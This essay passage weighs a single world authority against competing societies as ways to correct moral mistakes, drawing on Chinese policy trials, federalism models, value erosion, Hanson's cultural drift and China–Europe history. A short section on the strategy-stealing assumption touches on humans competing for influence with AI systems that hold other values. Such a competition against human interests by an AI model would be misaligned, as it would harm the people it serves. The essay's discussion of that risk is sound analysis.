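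Societies may also want more than one example before they change. Zollman distinguishes between ideas that people adopt after a single contact and ideas that they adopt only after several. If a society needs to see two others adopt a correction first, the ten independent societies have a 26 percent chance of providing both examples in one generation, compared with a 65 percent chance of providing one.

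### Trials run from the centre

A central authority could run better trials than independent societies in one respect, because it could choose the trial regions at random. Countries that ban cages early are probably those where a ban is cheap or where most people already dislike cages, so their success is weak evidence of how a ban would work elsewhere.

China shows how such trials can work in practice, though on a national scale and with other countries for comparison. For decades, its central government has tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, call these experiments among the most systematic in history. In a summary for the Cato Institute, also titled *Policy Experimentation in China*, they describe using 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries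 and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

The ministries placed more than 80 percent of the experiments in areas with above-average economic development, and *Policy Experimentation in China* attributes much of this to misaligned incentives. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and nobody could match those resources when a policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem, so its national policies were distorted.

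Suppose a policy brings a gain of 10 to rich districts, where a fifth of the people live, and a loss of 5 to everyone else. Its average effect on the country is a loss of 2. If four out of five trial sites are rich, the average trial shows a gain of 7, and extra effort by ambitious officials might push this to 10. Hundreds of accurate measurements would then lead the government to extend a harmful policy to the whole country.

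A world authority could correct the selection of sites by using a lottery. Local officials' extra effort would be harder to prevent, because their careers would still depend on pleasing the centre. In a trial of moral reforms, they would also have a reason to hide people the reforms had hurt. Wang and Yang judge that China's institutions allow experiments on an unparalleled scale, but that its politics limits what the government learns from them.

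Ministries also decide what to test, and a ministry whose officials think hens do not matter will never commission a trial to find out whether they do. A separate power, or a state in a loose federation, could start such a trial without permission.

### Why separate governments may try the wrong things

The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic case for this freedom in 1932, when he wrote that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". Lawyers have since used the remark to argue that states should be allowed to decide on assisted suicide and medical marijuana, as Cai and Treisman (2007) recount in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*.

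In their 2012 slides, *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, the political economist Steven Callander and the economist Bård Harstad say Brandeis took for granted that states will not simply wait for others to experiment, and that their preferences are similar enough for one state's results to be useful to the rest.

Suppose two districts can each test a new policy at a cost of 3. Each test has an even chance of success, and a successful policy is worth 10 to any district that uses it. If one district runs a test, the other can wait and copy the result, which is worth 5 on average. If the second district also ran a test, its chance of getting a good policy would rise to 75 percent, but it would average only 4.5 after paying for the test. So it waits, and the district that ran the test averages 2. Their expected total is 7, but it would be 9 if both ran tests.

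A district can discourage this by testing something its neighbour would not want to copy. If each designs its test so that a copy is worth only 6 to the other, waiting is worth 3 and running a test is worth 3.5. Both then run tests, and each gets more than the 2 the lone experimenter got. But together they still get only 7, because neither can make full use of what the other learns.

In the full model, from Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), districts with different preferences choose both whether to experiment and what to try. It would be best for them to try similar policies, so that all could use the results. Left to themselves, they choose less similar policies to stop others from free-riding. So some variety exists only to make discoveries hard to share, unlike the useful exploration that helped the students in pairs.

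Free-riding is probably a smaller problem for moral reforms than for technical ones. People who ban hen cages because they think them cruel get what they wanted even if the whole world copies them for free. But working out how to house millions of hens without cages is expensive, and a government in no hurry can let another pay for it. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen cite risk aversion as another reason American states experiment less than admirers of Brandeis suppose.

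Callander and Harstad propose a central government that later imposes one policy on every district. Each district wants its own policy to become the common one, so it has a reason to experiment and to choose a policy that others could accept. Callander and Harstad call this government "clumsy". In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander says it can't dictate much but can nudge states in the same direction, which is far less power than a singleton has.

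A district wins the contest by coming up with something that the others already find acceptable. On moral questions, this gives it little reason to try a practice that most of them consider absurd or offensive, even if they are mistaken.

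## Whether competition between societies wears values away or keeps them sound

An unpopular moral reform may also weaken the society that tries it. If a country grows slightly more slowly than its neighbours because it banned cages, or because it spent years arguing about them, the country and its reform could both lose ground even if the reform is right. Many writers on the long-term future fear that competition will in this way wear away most of what is worth having. Hanson fears that societies with too little competition will pick up harmful values and keep them. Both fears are about selection, in which societies with some traits grow or spread while societies without them lose ground.

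### How the erosion would happen

Bostrom argued in 2004 that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything people care about. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, consciousness doesn't help digital minds compete for work, so they gradually lose it, much as whales lost their legs. Assadi credits Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, with the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition will leave the future permanently and drastically worse than it could have been.

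Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how competition wears values away. Competitors all want more of one thing, such as profit or territory, and one of them finds a way to get more by giving up something else of value. The others must do the same or fail. Once everyone left has done it, nobody has an advantage, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process then repeats with something else they value.

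Egg farming fits this pattern. A farmer who moved hens from a yard into cages could sell eggs for less than the neighbours could. When the neighbours did the same, the farmer's advantage disappeared, but the hens stayed in the cages.

Alexander lists several things that slow the process. Competitors may have resources to spare, face physical limits on what they can sacrifice, need to please customers, or manage to coordinate. Technology can remove the physical limits. For example, hens that never saw the sun used to get rickets, until farmers began adding vitamin D to their feed.

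*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of several replies to *Meditations on Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them only 95 percent selfish would be enough for niceness to win. Suppose this means that people give their own welfare 95 percent of the weight and everyone else's 5 percent. They will then turn down a gain of 1 if others would lose more than 19 in total. That would stop someone from poisoning a town's water to save a little money, but it would not stop the arms race in the earlier example, where a power that arms against a restrained rival gains 1 and the rival loses 2. The objection also leaves open why the 5 percent would last. If kinder competitors grow more slowly, selection will reduce kindness too.

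Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which left the first farmers hungrier and sicker than foragers. The farmers won because there were more of them. Suppose a valley could feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Even if each farmer was only half as strong as a forager, the farmers together would be five times as strong. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Even foragers who saw what was wrong with farming could still have lost their land. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi points out that nobody chose it for humanity, so it was not really a mistake.

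Competition can also change what people want. If humanity ever gets the power to stop competing and choose its future, competition will already have shaped the values of the people choosing. Someone whose ancestors had farmed for two hundred generations might see no reason to go back to foraging, and might be right. Farming eventually made cities, books and modern medicine possible, although the first farmers got none of these.

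Some pessimism about the long run comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth returns people to poverty. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) accepts that general poverty must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and time is unlimited. But nobody can assume that these premises held in any particular period. The Roman Empire, for instance, seems to have made ordinary people better off, and Sparta worse off. Even if poverty always returns eventually, a society's institutions can matter a great deal for centuries before it does.

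Competition does seem weak at present. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and they have not collapsed as a result. Assadi gives two reasons why this weakness may be temporary. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, which cannot continue if growth stops and population catches up. Technology also changes too quickly for any one set of institutions to defeat all the others before the conditions that favoured it are gone. If technology stopped changing, the institutions best suited to the conditions would have time to displace the rest.

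### A small handicap over a thousand years

Suppose two societies start out the same size. One grows by 2.0 percent a year. The other spends time and money on examining its values, and grows by 1.8 percent. After *t* years, the reflective society's share of their combined output is

1.018ᵗ / (1.018ᵗ + 1.020ᵗ)

| Years | Share of the reflective society |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 500 | 27% |
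| 1,000 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 2% |

Nobody would notice a difference of 0.2 points in any one year, and no war or conquest is needed to produce this result.

The example assumes that both societies can keep growing for a long time. After 1,000 years, even the slower, reflective society would produce about 56 million times as much as it did at the start. If physical limits stopped all growth after 200 years, it would still have 40 percent of the two societies' combined output. The example also assumes that the handicap is permanent. A society that reflected for one century and then grew as fast as its rival would keep a 45 percent share.

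The calculation also assumes that reflection has no practical benefits, which seems too harsh. If the faster society suffered an avoidable disaster about every 350 years and lost half its output each time, it would do no better than the slower one. Reflection might well prevent a civil war or a ruinous ideology, though nobody knows how often.

Finally, the reflective society could still live well with only 12 percent of the total. It would be far richer than before, and it could keep living by its own values if it could defend itself. It would have lost influence over everyone else, and that loss would be serious if its reflection had turned up something everyone else needed to hear, or if the larger society decided to take it over.

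### Rivals who have no reason to agree

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. The first is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race, where an agreement may be hard to reach but nobody wants it to fail. In the second, good values lose even when the parties waste nothing, because somebody with different values has a competitive advantage.

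People who think good values have no such handicap usually rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is named after a mathematical argument about games such as noughts and crosses. In that game, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure way to win.

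*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to humans competing with AI systems that do not share their values. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. Someone who wants to fill the world with happy people can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two need to behave differently only when they spend those resources. If the assumption holds, a group that starts with 30 percent of the world's resources can expect to end up with about 30 percent of the influence.

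Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might not hold. One is that some agents might want power and growth for their own sake. In a race to settle space, an agent that values paperclips and one that values happy people would both rather not burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 percent faster, since neither could then use it, so they have something to negotiate about. An agent that only wants to expand would burn the galaxy. A treaty would offer it nothing, because it doesn't mind the waste the treaty is meant to prevent.

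Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. A society that refuses to lie, break its promises or torture prisoners has fewer options than one that will do whatever works. The most competitive way to run an economy might also involve a great deal of suffering, as cages do on a small scale. Carlsmith thinks the past century is too small a sample to show which of all possible political systems is the most competitive, although people sometimes take comfort from how well liberal democracies competed during it.

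A society may also have to spend resources looking after vulnerable people. Human beings need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an enemy can threaten them. A rival that doesn't care about anyone so fragile can use those resources for something else. Similarly, agents who don't mind whether their successors share their values don't have to spend resources passing those values on.

The last of these handicaps is reflection. Some agents may win because they never stop to ask whether their strategy is causing suffering, even though the answer would horrify them. This is the most worrying case for moral correction because it puts those who take the first step at a disadvantage. A careless society might have quite decent values and still do terrible things, while its more thoughtful rival falls behind.

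If agreement will not work, the alternative is to keep dangerous competitors from arising or growing too strong. This could require limits on reproduction, space settlement, military power and the kinds of minds people may create. Carlsmith finds the prospect frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control.

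This is an argument for a singleton over ordinary treaties, since no treaty can satisfy a power that wants only to expand. But the other powers could make a treaty with one another to stop it while it was weak. They would need a singleton only if they could not hold that coalition together, or if one defector could hide a dangerous competitor until it was too late to stop it.

The test is also somewhat unfair, as Carlsmith admits, because anyone who wants to show that good values are at a disadvantage can pick a rival that would beat them. One can invent such a rival for almost any set of values, but real competition might never produce it. Competition could still produce one gradually, because people who begin to enjoy power for its own sake may already have a slight advantage over people who want it for something else.

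One reader on a forum replied that the danger is limited even if such agents arise, because resources in space are so far apart that whoever reaches them first can probably defend them easily. The reader put the chance of this at about 80 percent. If the expanding agents take almost nothing extra in that case and almost everything otherwise, ignoring them would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent.

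The 80 percent is a guess about the physics and engineering of wars that nobody has fought. For example, the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. The same discussion also covered vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything within reach once somebody started it. The reader thought it about 40 percent likely that an advanced civilization could cause it. If somebody would certainly do so once it was possible, and if that possibility is independent of the first guess, the expected loss rises from 20 to 52 percent. Defences that take few resources don't help against such a weapon, and preventing its use might require policing everywhere.

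The estimate also covers only resources that one group takes from another. It leaves out gradual changes in a society's values, which can happen even when its borders are secure.

### The case for patience

The best-known reply to the fear that competition erodes values is that a society with good values can compete first and act on them later. Assadi traces this reply to the researcher Carl Shulman, who in 2012 compared two civilizations settling an empty universe. One wants rich and happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can copy the second's methods, expand at nearly full speed, and make people happy once there are no reachable galaxies left to claim.

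Shulman estimated how much this would slow the first civilization down. Its probes need enormous amounts of stored information to navigate and build, so instructions for what to do afterwards might add only a billionth to the data. The extra weight might slow each probe by a trillionth. When the fastest probes had gone ten billion light-years, those carrying the instructions would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is much less than the random delays along the way. The race also ends, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so this tiny disadvantage doesn't have unlimited time to become decisive.

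Hanson accepted the logic but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control, because a civilization would have to compete ruthlessly for billions of years without coming to like it. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman had also argued that computers can compare many copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate as genes do.

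Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that selection will favour people who care about the distant future over people who care only about themselves in the near term. The first group has a reason to save, gain influence and raise successors who share their aims, while the second will spend what they have.

Two investors show how strong this effect could be. Both earn 5 percent a year. One spends 3 percent of the fortune each year, so it grows by 2 percent, while the more patient one spends 2 percent, so it grows by 3 percent. If the patient investor starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, that share will be about 57 percent after 500 years, because the same arithmetic that shrank the reflective society also works in favour of anyone willing to save.

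Christiano argues that history does not look like this because animals, including humans, mostly follow drives and habits instead of reasoning backwards from distant goals, and because they cannot copy themselves exactly. A founder may endow a charity, but the charity has to hire staff, and over the generations its aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. If machines or organisations could pass on their aims exactly, long-term values would have a much better chance.

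In the argument's two further steps, Christiano believes that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic once their short-term interests drop out, and that altruists would create most of the world's value even with only 1 percent of its resources. *Should we expect the future to be good?* challenges every premise and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. It also replaces Christiano's altruists and egoists with people who care about the long term and people who care about the short term, because the original version is much less plausible. A cruel person who wants their own dynasty to rule for ever, for example, also has a strong reason to save.

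One participant in the discussion of *Why might the future be good?* suggested that the first systems able to hold their values steady may be too inefficient to survive against competitors whose values drift, even though the same systems could survive as a singleton. Christiano thought humanity would probably manage this problem, and put the probability between 50 and 90 percent.

Dai also objected, in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, that people who have not thought much about the distant future may value it less than they would after reflection, and so leave most of it to rivals who want it more. They may also fail to understand a clever strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano agreed that people might make serious mistakes, such as handing their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

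Patience can also make moral mistakes harder to correct. A civilization that copies its values perfectly for billions of years will copy its mistakes too. To avoid this, it would have to preserve its willingness to change its mind while allowing everything else to change. Christiano expects people's long-term values to include support for reflection. But if societies always postpone reflection until after the next stage of competition, those who suffer from today's mistakes, such as hens whose interests are ignored, get no help in the meantime.

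### When competition rewards cooperation

Patience is a way to keep good values despite competition, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition produced many of those values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so natural selection gave humans affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which help large groups work together.

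Millidge also doubts that the winners of a ruthless contest would all be alike. Plankton face some of the fiercest competition on Earth, in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one species does very well, others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Rival powers do something similar when they ally against whichever of them is growing too strong.

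Cooperative values do not evolve everywhere, and Millidge gives six conditions for them:

- The agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain from dealing with one another.
- Cheating is possible, but the others can keep it in check.
- They remember how others have behaved, and meet again.
- They can communicate.
- They cannot calculate the best moment to cheat in every case, so they rely on rules such as "do not steal".

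A singleton removes the first condition, since nobody can form a coalition against it. Millidge therefore thinks a singleton's original values matter enormously, while the values in a world of many agents depend more on what lets those agents get along.

Farmed animals show how narrow this kind of morality can be. Hens cannot punish a farmer or refuse to trade, and slaves and conquered peoples were often in much the same position. One participant in the discussion of Millidge's talk observed that competition has produced goodness between humans of similar strength, but that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. If competition gives people a reason to be decent only to those who can help or hurt them, it cannot correct moral mistakes that harm the weakest.

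Another participant distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful. An ally who only finds you useful will turn on you once that becomes more useful. Businesses have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only businesses would be dead. Millidge mostly agreed, and claimed only that competition can produce goodness, as it did when a very long and brutal competition produced humans and their moral feelings. That is enough to refute the idea that competition must destroy everything of value.

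### Hanson's argument that values decay without competition

Millidge says that when competition slackens, most random changes make things worse. Hanson has built a whole theory of modern history on a similar thought, and set it out in essays of 2025 and 2026. It concerns the norms that a whole society shares, such as how long people study before they start a family and what earns them respect. Single families cannot easily change such norms for themselves. In Hanson's view, norms stay healthy mainly because societies with worse ones shrink or vanish while societies with better ones spread. He thinks this process has broken down, for these reasons:

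- **There are few cultures left.** Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and these have largely merged into one culture shared by elites around the world.
- **Selection is weak.** People are healthy, rich and at peace, so cultures hardly ever die. The main remaining pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to make a difference.
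- **Change is fast.** The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, so norms that suited people's grandparents may not suit them. People also admire activists who change the culture for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with survival.

If all this is true, shared norms will drift, mostly in harmful ways. Hanson calls the resulting norms maladaptive, meaning that people who live by them will tend to leave fewer descendants and successors.

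A simple model shows why the strength of selection matters so much. Suppose that in each century every sound society has a chance *u* of picking up a harmful norm. A fraction *d* of the harmed societies then disappear, and offshoots of the survivors, both sound and harmed, take their places in proportion to their numbers. If *d* is greater than *u*, the share of sound societies settles at

(*d* − *u*) / (*d*(1 − *u*))

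With *u* at 30 percent and *d* at 50 percent, 57 percent of societies are sound in the long run. If *d* falls to 30 percent or below, the share of sound societies shrinks towards zero. Peace lowers *d*, and rapid cultural change raises *u*, so a world could go from mostly sound to almost entirely unsound without anybody making an unusually bad decision.

Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations fewer than 2 percent of the original number remain. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, isolated groups with large families, such as the Amish, might then come to dominate the world. He calls this a straightforward projection of current trends and admits that it is naive, but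 thinks it more likely than any other equally detailed scenario.

Projections like this are very sensitive to small changes. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every twenty years would number 13 billion after three centuries. If it doubled every forty years, perhaps because more of its children left, it would reach only 72 million.

Hanson thinks people who want a global authority to protect human values are repeating the reasoning of forager bands, which used shared norms to suppress dangerous competition among their members. That reasoning made sense while those values were stable. If they are drifting quickly, a world government founded to protect them would also protect the errors. Hanson would prefer to combine whatever is precious, such as open inquiry, with a way of life that can spread by itself. He thinks capitalism is now the strongest force for adaptation and suggests, for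 example, letting investors pay parents to raise children who will be profitable.

A world government might also decay internally. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age. A firm that rots goes bankrupt and another replaces it, but nothing would replace a world government.

### Objections to the drift argument

Ideas can spread without anyone dying. The British Empire abolished slavery while the slave owners were still alive, so fertility can't be the only way better norms replace worse ones. Allowing societies to correct themselves makes a large difference in the model. Suppose no society ever disappears, but each harmed society has a 10 percent chance per century of noticing the problem and fixing it. Then 27 percent of societies are sound in the long run, even with *u* still at 30 percent. If the chance of repair is 50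 percent, 77 percent are sound.

A singleton could also make such repairs, and would be sound 27 or 77 percent of the time. It could not rely on selection between societies, because there would be only one. So if Hanson is right that most cultural change has little to do with whether a norm works, a singleton would be worse off than a set of rivals. If people are fairly good at noticing what is going wrong, it might still correct its mistakes well enough.

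Fertility is a test of this, and so far the result is discouraging. Many governments know that births are falling and have spent money on the problem, but few have had much success. But they have been trying for only a few decades, and Hanson's projection spans centuries.

Hanson's critics also dispute the first premise. The Roman elite, Catholic Europe before the printing press, and the late nineteenth-century world of steamships and telegraphs all seemed fairly uniform, and each later broke up. China's rise and the growth of separate online communities may be breaking up today's shared culture too. Others reply that people in these communities still live under the same laws, which limits how differently they can live.

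The Amish are a questionable example of a culture that could take over. They live inside a larger society that defends them and provides medicine and markets. If that society shrank, they would have to supply these things themselves or go without. Defenders of the argument answer that such groups once lived without modern technology and could do so again, though less comfortably. New technology might also change everything long before three hundred years pass.

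Finally, some readers doubt that the shared culture is harmful. They point out that it has made people healthier and richer than ever before, and that millions risk their lives to join it. Hanson's supporters reply that comfort today does not show that a way of life can last. Both points seem right. Migration is evidence about whether people like living in a society, but people can like a society whose birth rate is too low to sustain it.

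### Whether the values that survive are correct

Readers have asked Hanson what standard makes a value maladaptive. He answers that people are living things, and that a lineage soon dies out if it does not behave adaptively. Any other goal that people have for their descendants therefore depends on adaptive behaviour.

This is a good reason to care about survival, but whether values last doesn't show whether they are right. The Shakers, a Christian sect who practised celibacy, dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. They also believed in pacifism and the equality of the sexes, and their decline is not evidence for or against either belief. Conversely, Hanson says that the religions and norms of the farming era evolved to support war, because war drove selection between societies. Those values were adaptive, but most people now think many of them were terrible.

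Hanson's prediction that capitalism will eventually weaken the norms that now restrain it has the same gap. Even if he is right, that would not show that anyone should welcome the result, just as economists do not support price controls merely because voters like them.

Competition has destroyed plenty of superstition and bad government as well as things of value, so writers who fear erosion can make the opposite mistake if they assume that whatever it destroys must have been valuable. Assadi treats fitness and moral worth as separate properties that may be correlated but are unlikely to match perfectly. If that is right, competition's effect on a mistaken value depends on whether the mistake strengthens or weakens the society that holds it.

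| What the mistake does to a society | Among competing powers | Under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | Rivals overtake the society, or it copies them | The mistake lasts until people inside notice and act |
| Makes little difference | The mistake lasts until people are persuaded | The mistake lasts until people are persuaded |
| Strengthens it | The mistake spreads, and a society that gives it up falls behind | The authority can give it up without being overtaken |

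Hanson's falling birth rates belong in the first row, where rivals help. Slavery in a cotton economy and cages in an egg industry, at least while they are profitable, belong in the third row, where rivals do harm. A singleton has an advantage in the third row only if the people who run it want to use that advantage, and they may be the ones profiting from these practices.

Many of today's possible mistakes probably belong in the middle row. A country that keeps too many people in prison, or does too little for the world's poor, may grow about as fast as one that does neither. Competition between societies will neither wear away such practices nor reinforce them much, so correcting them depends on who is free to object and whether anyone in power has to listen.

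## What history shows about divided and unified powers

No single authority has ever ruled the whole world. Even the largest empires had neighbours they could not subdue, such as Persia for Rome and the steppe nomads for China, so historians can only compare more unified regions with more divided ones. They most often compare China with Europe. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 1,418 years of unified rule in China between 221 BCE and 1911. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,142, which is still more than half the period. Its count is presumably lower because it requires a dynasty to have held more of the country. In Europe, no ruler since the fall of Rome has held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

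### Why small states might be good for new ideas

Many scholars think this division helped Europeans to develop new ideas and keep them. The philosopher David Hume made an early version of the argument in his 1742 essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*. He wrote that small states help learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences*, 2022). Hume thought a great reputation could silence people as effectively as a king could, but that neighbouring states that traded with one another were also jealous of one another, so they did not easily accept each other's opinions. His example was the philosophy of Descartes, which the French admired until critics in other countries exposed its weak points. China, he argued, had one language and one law, so the authority of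 Confucius spread throughout the country and nobody had the courage to resist it.

Hume wanted states to be separate but in close contact, much like the pairs of students in Derex and Boyd's experiment, who worked apart and then visited each other.

Ko and colleagues quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr's remark that many of the most innovative thinkers "took advantage of" Europe's competing states. A writer who offended one ruler could move to the territory of another, who might be glad to annoy the first. This worked for moral ideas as well as scientific ones. In the 1680s John Locke and the French Protestant Pierre Bayle both wrote defences of religious toleration while in exile in the Dutch Republic.

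Divided power was slow to correct religious persecution in France. Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, and French Protestants regained a legal civil status only in 1787. Writers in Amsterdam and Rotterdam could safely argue for toleration for a century before the French government acted on their arguments.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe was lucky never to get another Roman Empire. As Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues summarise the book, division prevented any one ruler from shutting down an innovation, and military competition pushed states to improve their institutions. It also mattered that several of these states were similarly strong. Tiny, fragile states, such as Southeast Asia had, would not have given thinkers or institutions the same protection.

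A unified government can keep ideas from spreading without banning them. China chose its officials by examinations on the Confucian classics, which gave ambitious young men a strong reason to spend their youth studying those texts. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think this system could produce an efficient bureaucracy but not a scientific revolution. A world authority might unintentionally narrow people's thinking in the same way through its hiring alone.

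### The Ming fleets and Columbus

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages with enormous fleets that got as far as East Africa. Then the court stopped the voyages, and China had no other ruler who could continue them. Christopher Columbus could keep looking for a patron. Portugal turned him down, he failed to win support from England or France, and the rulers of Spain refused him before finally agreeing in 1492. The geographer Jared Diamond attributes this difference to Europe's political division. In China, he wrote, "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

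Historians have doubts about this story. Zheng He's fleets followed known trade routes to display the emperor's power and collect tribute, not to explore. The voyages were very expensive, and the Mongols were threatening the northern frontier. A government paying for both from one budget could sensibly have put the frontier first, and in 1449 the Mongols captured an emperor. Chinese merchants also kept trading by sea after the decision, often illegally, and the court legalised much of their trade in 1567.

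The experts who advised against Columbus were also right. He had badly underestimated the size of the Earth, and he and his crews would have died at sea if they had not reached a continent they didn't know existed. His success owed a lot to chance, and Hume opens his essay by warning that nothing in the study of human affairs takes more care than telling chance from causes.

The story does show that when power is divided, a project goes ahead if any one power says yes. That helps when the project is good, but Columbus's project was a catastrophe for the people of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where he founded a colony. The Spanish conquered and enslaved them, and within a few decades most of them were dead. A single authority over all of Europe might have kept refusing Columbus, which would at least have delayed this.

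### Why China unified and Europe did not

Ko and colleagues explain the difference by the threats each region faced. China's serious invaders before 1800 all came from the north. Western Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, including Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and later Ottomans.

In the model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders may attack at one end or at both, and do less damage the further inland they get. Each state chooses a capital and pays for an army there. The army's strength falls with the square of the distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. People revolt if too few of them are safe, and a state that cannot pay for its army does not last.

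In an example with invented numbers, the whole continent yields 350 in taxes. An army costs the square of the strength it has at home, and it loses 2.5 units of strength after marching a quarter of the way across the continent and 10 units after marching halfway. Capitals stand a quarter of the way in from the threatened frontier, but an empire with two frontiers to defend puts its capital in the middle.

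| Threat | One empire | Two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, at one end (15 units needed there) | Army of 17.5 costs 306 out of 350: survives | Exposed state's army costs 306 out of 175: fails |
| Milder, at both ends (10 units needed at each) | Army of 20 costs 400 out of 350: fails | Each army of 12.5 costs 156 out of 175: both survive |

China resembles the first row and Europe the second. Ko and colleagues tested the first part with Chinese records covering about two thousand years. Each extra nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a slightly lower chance that China was unified in that decade, but raised the chance of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long run. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade, so the effect is large. They could not repeat the test for Europe because counts of its states are available only by century.

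Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, used a simulation to test how much geography alone can explain. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon has a level of farm output, based on the best cereal that could grow there, and scores for rugged terrain, heat and cold. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE with every hexagon as an independent state and runs for 500 five-year rounds, until 1500 CE.

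Fertile hexagons are more likely to get into fights, usually with fertile neighbours. If the two belong to different states, the states go to war over them, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability

*Y*ᵢ / ((*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ)(1 + *d*))

where *Y* is a state's total output and *d* measures how difficult the terrain and climate are. On easy ground, where *d* is 0, a state with three times its rival's output wins 75 percent of the time. In mountains where *d* is 2, it wins 25 percent of the time and its rival 8 percent, and the other two thirds of wars change nothing. The winner takes one hexagon. Hexagons on a border can also secede, which happens more often in large states and rough country. Wars across the sea are a tenth as likely as wars on land, and a state can send only a third of its distant resources to fight them.

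The researchers ran the simulation 30 times. To measure unity, they squared each state's share of a region's hexagons and added the squares, so a region under one state scores 1 and a region with five equal states scores 0.2. China typically passed 0.5 around the year 500 and was close to 1 by 1500, when Europe was still at about 0.2.

They then removed parts of the geography. Making all land equally fertile changed very little. Without mountains, extreme climates or seas to slow conquest, Europe eventually unified, but still later than China, because China's best farmland lies close together while Europe's is scattered. The two regions unified at a similar pace only after the researchers removed both these obstacles and the differences in fertility.

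The simulation leaves out alliances, religion and rulers' plans, and it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. It is still good evidence that Europe's division did not depend on wise institutions or a love of liberty. But this makes the usual argument for division harder to test, because the mountains and coastlines that divided Europe could also have helped its trade and industry in other ways. Neither model includes thinkers or inventions, so they explain why Europe was divided but don't show that division made it inventive.

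### What division and unity cost

In Ko and colleagues' data for 1750, the average European paid 58 grams of silver a year in taxes and the average Chinese subject paid 12. These taxes equaled 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6 percent in China. Most of the European revenue went to wars and war debts. In their model, too, rival states arm against each other even when no outsider threatens them, while an empire without enemies spends nothing on its army.

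But when order broke down in China, the results were more catastrophic than in Europe. Before 1750, two wars in Europe and five in China each killed more than five million people. These figures are rough, and most of the victims died of hunger and disease. Between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, China lost about 30 million people, close to a third of its population. Europe's only collapse on this scale after the fall of Rome was the Black Death, and war did not cause it. When an empire falls, all its regions lose their protection at once. In divided Europe, the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 ruined much of Germany, but the Dutch cities prospered through it.

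Ko and colleagues suggest that these collapses help explain why China did not industrialise first, although one historian says it came very close in the fourteenth century. Before modern record-keeping, much knowledge existed only in people's heads, so it grew slowly with the population and was lost quickly when people died. A tradition of moral criticism could be lost in the same way, and if a singleton collapsed, no unharmed neighbour would be left to relearn it from.

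China's low taxes are a weaker argument for a singleton than they seem. In the model, an emperor leaves some people undefended against invaders and lowers taxes to keep them from revolting. A world authority would face no invaders, and with good enough surveillance it might not have to fear revolts either, in which case it would lack the emperor's reasons to keep taxes low.

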